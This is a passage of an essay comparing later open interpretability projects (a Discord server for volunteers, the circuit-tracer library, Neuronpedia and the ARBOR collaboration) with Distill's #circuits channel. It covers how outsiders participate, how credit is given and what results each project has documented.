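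The research moved inside a company because it needed large models and paid engineers, but that explains much less about why it no longer had an open channel. The original team had also worked for a company, and it had discussed its research with strangers. With Claude as the main object of study, outsiders could still have discussed methods and small models, but they could not have examined Claude itself, and staff would have had to be careful what they said about it.

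## Later open projects in interpretability compared with the channel

After Distill's hiatus, outsiders had other ways to take part in interpretability research. Four are comparable to #circuits: a Discord server where volunteers could form project teams; circuit-tracer, an open-source library for studying language models; Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting models' features; and ARBOR, an open investigation of models that reason step by step.

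None of the later projects' founders seems to have named #circuits as an inspiration. The circuit-tracer library descends from the Circuits thread, but only through its method. It implements a technique that Carter and Olah, among many others, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread. The projects' other similarities to the channel may only reflect how people usually organise online.

| | #circuits | Discord server | circuit-tracer | Neuronpedia | ARBOR |
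|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Anyone | Anyone, including beginners | Anyone can use or extend the code | Anyone | Anyone |
| What they share | One vision network and images of its neurons | A list of open problems | Code and ready-made features | Feature pages, graphs and data | Questions about reasoning models |
| Where they coordinate | Slack | Discord | GitHub | Slack, GitHub and email | GitHub discussions and video calls |
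| Who decides what appears | Existing authors | Unknown | Maintainers for the code, users for their own studies | The site's team for code and featured graphs, users for their own graphs | Unknown |
| Credit | Authorship or thanks | Unknown | Collective thanks for code | Names in newsletter posts | Authorship of papers; otherwise unknown |
| Documented results | Nine articles, two outside co-authors | None | Added code and later studies | Thousands of graphs, some new tools | At least one paper |

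### A Discord server for people without a project

*Creating a Discord server for Mechanistic Interpretability Projects* explains that the founder started the server because AI Safety Camp, a programme that places applicants in research teams, had turned away many people interested in the subject. The camp's most popular project, on how transformers carry out searches, was the first choice of 46 applicants. The founder had heard that a lack of project proposals was one of the main bottlenecks.

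On the server, people could propose projects, find teammates and get some guidance from researchers. The founder welcomed people who doubted they were ready, because many projects seemed to need only basic computer science skills. The founder also offered to lead the first project, on transformers that learn to imitate another AI system's learning process.

The person who compiled the list of 200 open problems suggested it as a source of projects, and the founder replied that the server already linked to it. The founder thought the field had plenty of problems and willing people, but no good way to get those people started.

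A commenter asked why they could not use the Discord server of EleutherAI, an open research group. That server had more than 22,000 members and active interpretability channels. The new server's founder answered that small projects of this kind did not seem to be happening there, and that it was not a place for beginners' questions. The #circuits channel had encouraged such questions, and newcomers there could also join a team already studying a particular network. On the new server, each project would need its own leader and question, and project leaders were already scarce.

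Nobody seems to have published an account of what the server produced. The founder would have counted it a success if it led to even a few projects that would not have happened otherwise, including ones that later moved to private groups. The server could have succeeded by that standard without any public record of it.

### What circuit-tracer lets an outsider do

Most users of circuit-tracer never need to join a group or ask for a project. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents the library as a way to make circuit research possible without much technical experience or computing power. Michael Hanna is at the University of Amsterdam, and the other three authors are at Anthropic. Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski did the work through Anthropic's fellowship programme.

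The library relies on transcoders, which are separate networks that learn to imitate blocks of neurons in a language model. A transcoder has far more features than the block has neurons, but only a few are active at once, which makes them easier to interpret. Training transcoders is expensive, so the library comes with ready-made ones for several public models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. An outsider can then trace a circuit in four steps:

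1. Choose a model and type the beginning of a sentence.
2. Let the library find the likeliest next words and work backwards to the features that contributed to them.
3. Hide the weaker connections, look at texts that activate the remaining features, then label the features and group similar ones.
4. Turn some features up or down and see whether the model's answer changes as expected.

The arithmetic in the second step resembles the way the Circuits thread read InceptionV1's weights. In the notation of *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the influence of one feature, $s$, on a later one, $t$, is

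$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the earlier feature's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The sum of these influences is the later feature's total input. The sum is exact only because the library freezes some of the model's other calculations, including attention, which determines which earlier words the model draws on. The resulting graph therefore describes a single sentence, and it often leaves out why the model attended to particular words.

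Hanna and colleagues tested the library on a result that Anthropic had already found in its own models. They prompted Gemma 2, a public Google model with 2 billion parameters, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas between Dallas and the answer, Austin. When they suppressed those features and strengthened ones for California, the model's probability for Austin fell from 44% to 9%, and Sacramento became the most likely answer at 30%. This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step, although the researchers chose the strength of the changes by hand. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that the same model also has shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin.

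*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses the library to examine why a reasoning model sometimes writes "Wait" and reconsiders, a question the library's authors had left open. The researchers traced only what differed between this model and its base model. Some of the influence on "Wait" came from earlier backtracking words in the same response, which suggests that the base model's machinery was partly repeating a pattern already in the text. They saw similar graphs when the model wrote "Wait" in the middle of its reasoning and when a typo in the prompt seemed to confuse it. These were case studies, so they do not establish how often the explanation holds.

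The work still takes time and judgement. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies the method to Gemma 3, which handles images as well as text. The researchers trained their own transcoders and had human experts work out the final circuit. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses Goodfire's own version of the algorithm, so it tests the method but not the library. Goodfire's researchers gave GPT-2 the start of a date range and looked for features that favoured a later end year. They found some, but one could promote 62, an earlier year, as the end of a range that began in 90.

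Hanna and colleagues invited users to contribute code and thanked earlier contributors without naming them. Zheng Zhao, whose team at Meta had trained a different kind of transcoder, later worked with Hanna to add support for it to the library.

### Neuronpedia and its users

People can also use circuit-tracer in a browser, without writing code, through Johnny Lin's website Neuronpedia. The site began as a game about explaining neurons and was meant to become a Wikipedia for the insides of AI models. Like OpenAI's Microscope, it now lets anyone look up a feature and share a link to it, but users can also alter features while a model is running and upload graphs they made elsewhere. Neuronpedia released its code in March 2025, so others can adapt parts of the site or run them separately.

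Language models now write many of the site's feature labels, which players used to write. The labels are not always good. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) gives an example in which one automatic method described a feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code, while a newer one labelled it "cities". Lin warned that the newer method might miss subtle patterns in longer texts.

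Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June 2025, and over 7,000 by August, according to Lindsey and colleagues. Lin reported a record of 100,000 automated requests to the site in a day. Ecosyste.ms recorded 794 GitHub stars and 98 copies of the code in April 2026. None of these figures measures how many people did research with the site. One person can make hundreds of graphs, and most could be quick experiments, so the numbers are hard to compare with Olah's estimate of 20 active participants in #circuits.

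Users can publish graphs on Neuronpedia without anyone's approval, which they could not do with articles in the Circuits thread. The Neuronpedia team chooses which graphs to feature in the site's menus, and users can ask by email or Slack to have theirs included. The team also reviews changes to the code. In June 2025 Lin named three people whose code the team had accepted, and apologised for a backlog of submissions that had built up during the launch of the graph tool.

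The largest joint study connected with the site came from established organisations. In August 2025 Lindsey and colleagues published *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, with 18 authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. One of them was Liv Gorton, who had found the missing curve detectors. The paper lists authors for each section and marks 11 people as core contributors, which shows who did what more clearly than the Circuits thread's joint citation.

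For one section, four teams split the work of building and testing 11 types of transcoder. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, thought this would have been slower and more burdensome for a single team. Lin also credited Anthropic's staff with spending significant time helping other organisations apply the method. Even with an open library, professional researchers who were new to the method still needed experts to teach them.

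The teams also documented problems that a user of the website could easily miss. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without revealing a general method for addition. Other researchers had found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but the transcoders broke this structure into what looked like a table of separate sums. In many graphs, the transcoders failed to reproduce so much of the calculation that the researchers could not trace the important circuits.

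### Cheap tools and scattered results

By April 2026, Neuronpedia's contributors thought that building tools was no longer the main difficulty. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) argued that with AI, building an interpretability tool or starting a research project often took only a few dollars and a good prompt, but the results were unorganised and hard to find. People kept asking the team which tools were current and whether anyone had replicated a particular paper.

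Neuronpedia's *Interpretability Explorer* is a public map of papers, tools, replications and tutorials, grouped by topic. Anyone can suggest an addition by clicking on a topic, and editors help fill out the map. It was still labeled a beta several months after its launch, and the team does not seem to have published figures on how many people contribute.

Several projects by outsiders support the claim about cheap tools. Zach Goldfine, who was still learning interpretability through an online curriculum, built software for replicating papers on different models and used it to produce a draft replication of Anthropic's research on emotions in Claude. The draft used six public models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. A test like this can show whether similar patterns appear in models that outsiders can inspect.

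Goldfine's instructions explain how to have an AI coding agent replicate a paper and submit the results. That could produce far more replications than people have time to check. A map makes replications easier to find but not more reliable. Lin and colleagues wanted Goldfine's software to include better validation and comparisons with replications by people. Neuronpedia's code backlog suggests that reviewing contributions was already a bottleneck, as it had been at Distill.

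Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning, introduced himself on Neuronpedia's Slack and presented a tool that looks for recurring patterns of connections in circuit graphs. The technique comes from systems biology, which had also influenced the Circuits thread. Lin and colleagues thought that AI agents were unlikely to try borrowing ideas from other fields like this, which they saw as an advantage for people, at least for now.

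Outsiders have continued to contribute since then. In July 2026, Neuronpedia published Andy Xu's attempt to translate a 1.5-billion-parameter model's internal states into ordinary language. The team found it surprisingly usable for simple concepts but could not reproduce more complex results, such as a model planning a poem. According to Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, the team released another community collaboration, with the MIT Media Lab, in October 2026.

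### ARBOR and research on a shared question

Neuronpedia's users mostly pursue separate questions. ARBOR (Analysis of Reasoning Behavior through Open Research) is closer to the Circuits thread because it invites people to work on a common subject in public. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, launched it with researchers at several universities to study how reasoning models work internally.

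Bau favoured openness because he thought laboratories wasted time and money by examining each new model separately and then publishing similar findings. In Northeastern University's *Northeastern professor leads open collaborative project to understand AI reasoning models*, he proposed doing the basic work together in public, while accepting that much other research would stay private. Anyone can join through discussion boards on GitHub, where early topics included deception and how models check their answers. More than 30 people had taken part when the university described the project, and the organisers hoped the discussions would lead to published papers.

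At least one paper came out of the project. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how a model detects that it has found the right answer. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to combine numbers to reach a target, such as making 28 from 20, 14 and 40. The model learned to try one calculation after another and mark whether each one worked, so the researchers could examine its internal state just before each mark.

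Lee and colleagues suspected that the model compared each result with the target number in the question. The model has 576 attention heads, which retrieve information from earlier text, and 33 of them attended substantially to the target when the model found a correct answer. Disabling as few as three of these heads stopped the model from recognising correct answers. Different ways of choosing which heads to disable produced different small groups with the same effect, so they concluded that they had found a necessary part of the process but not the whole circuit. They found similar components in a larger, general-purpose reasoning model, although most reasoning problems do not state the answer to check against.

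The paper's five authors were from Harvard, the University of Chicago, Northeastern and Google DeepMind. They said the work was part of ARBOR, but not whether they had met through it or whether anyone on the discussion boards had helped. Neither they nor Northeastern explained how a discussion becomes a paper or who qualifies as an author. ARBOR's open boards and shared subject make it the closest of the four projects to #circuits, but an ordinary collaboration could have produced the same paper.
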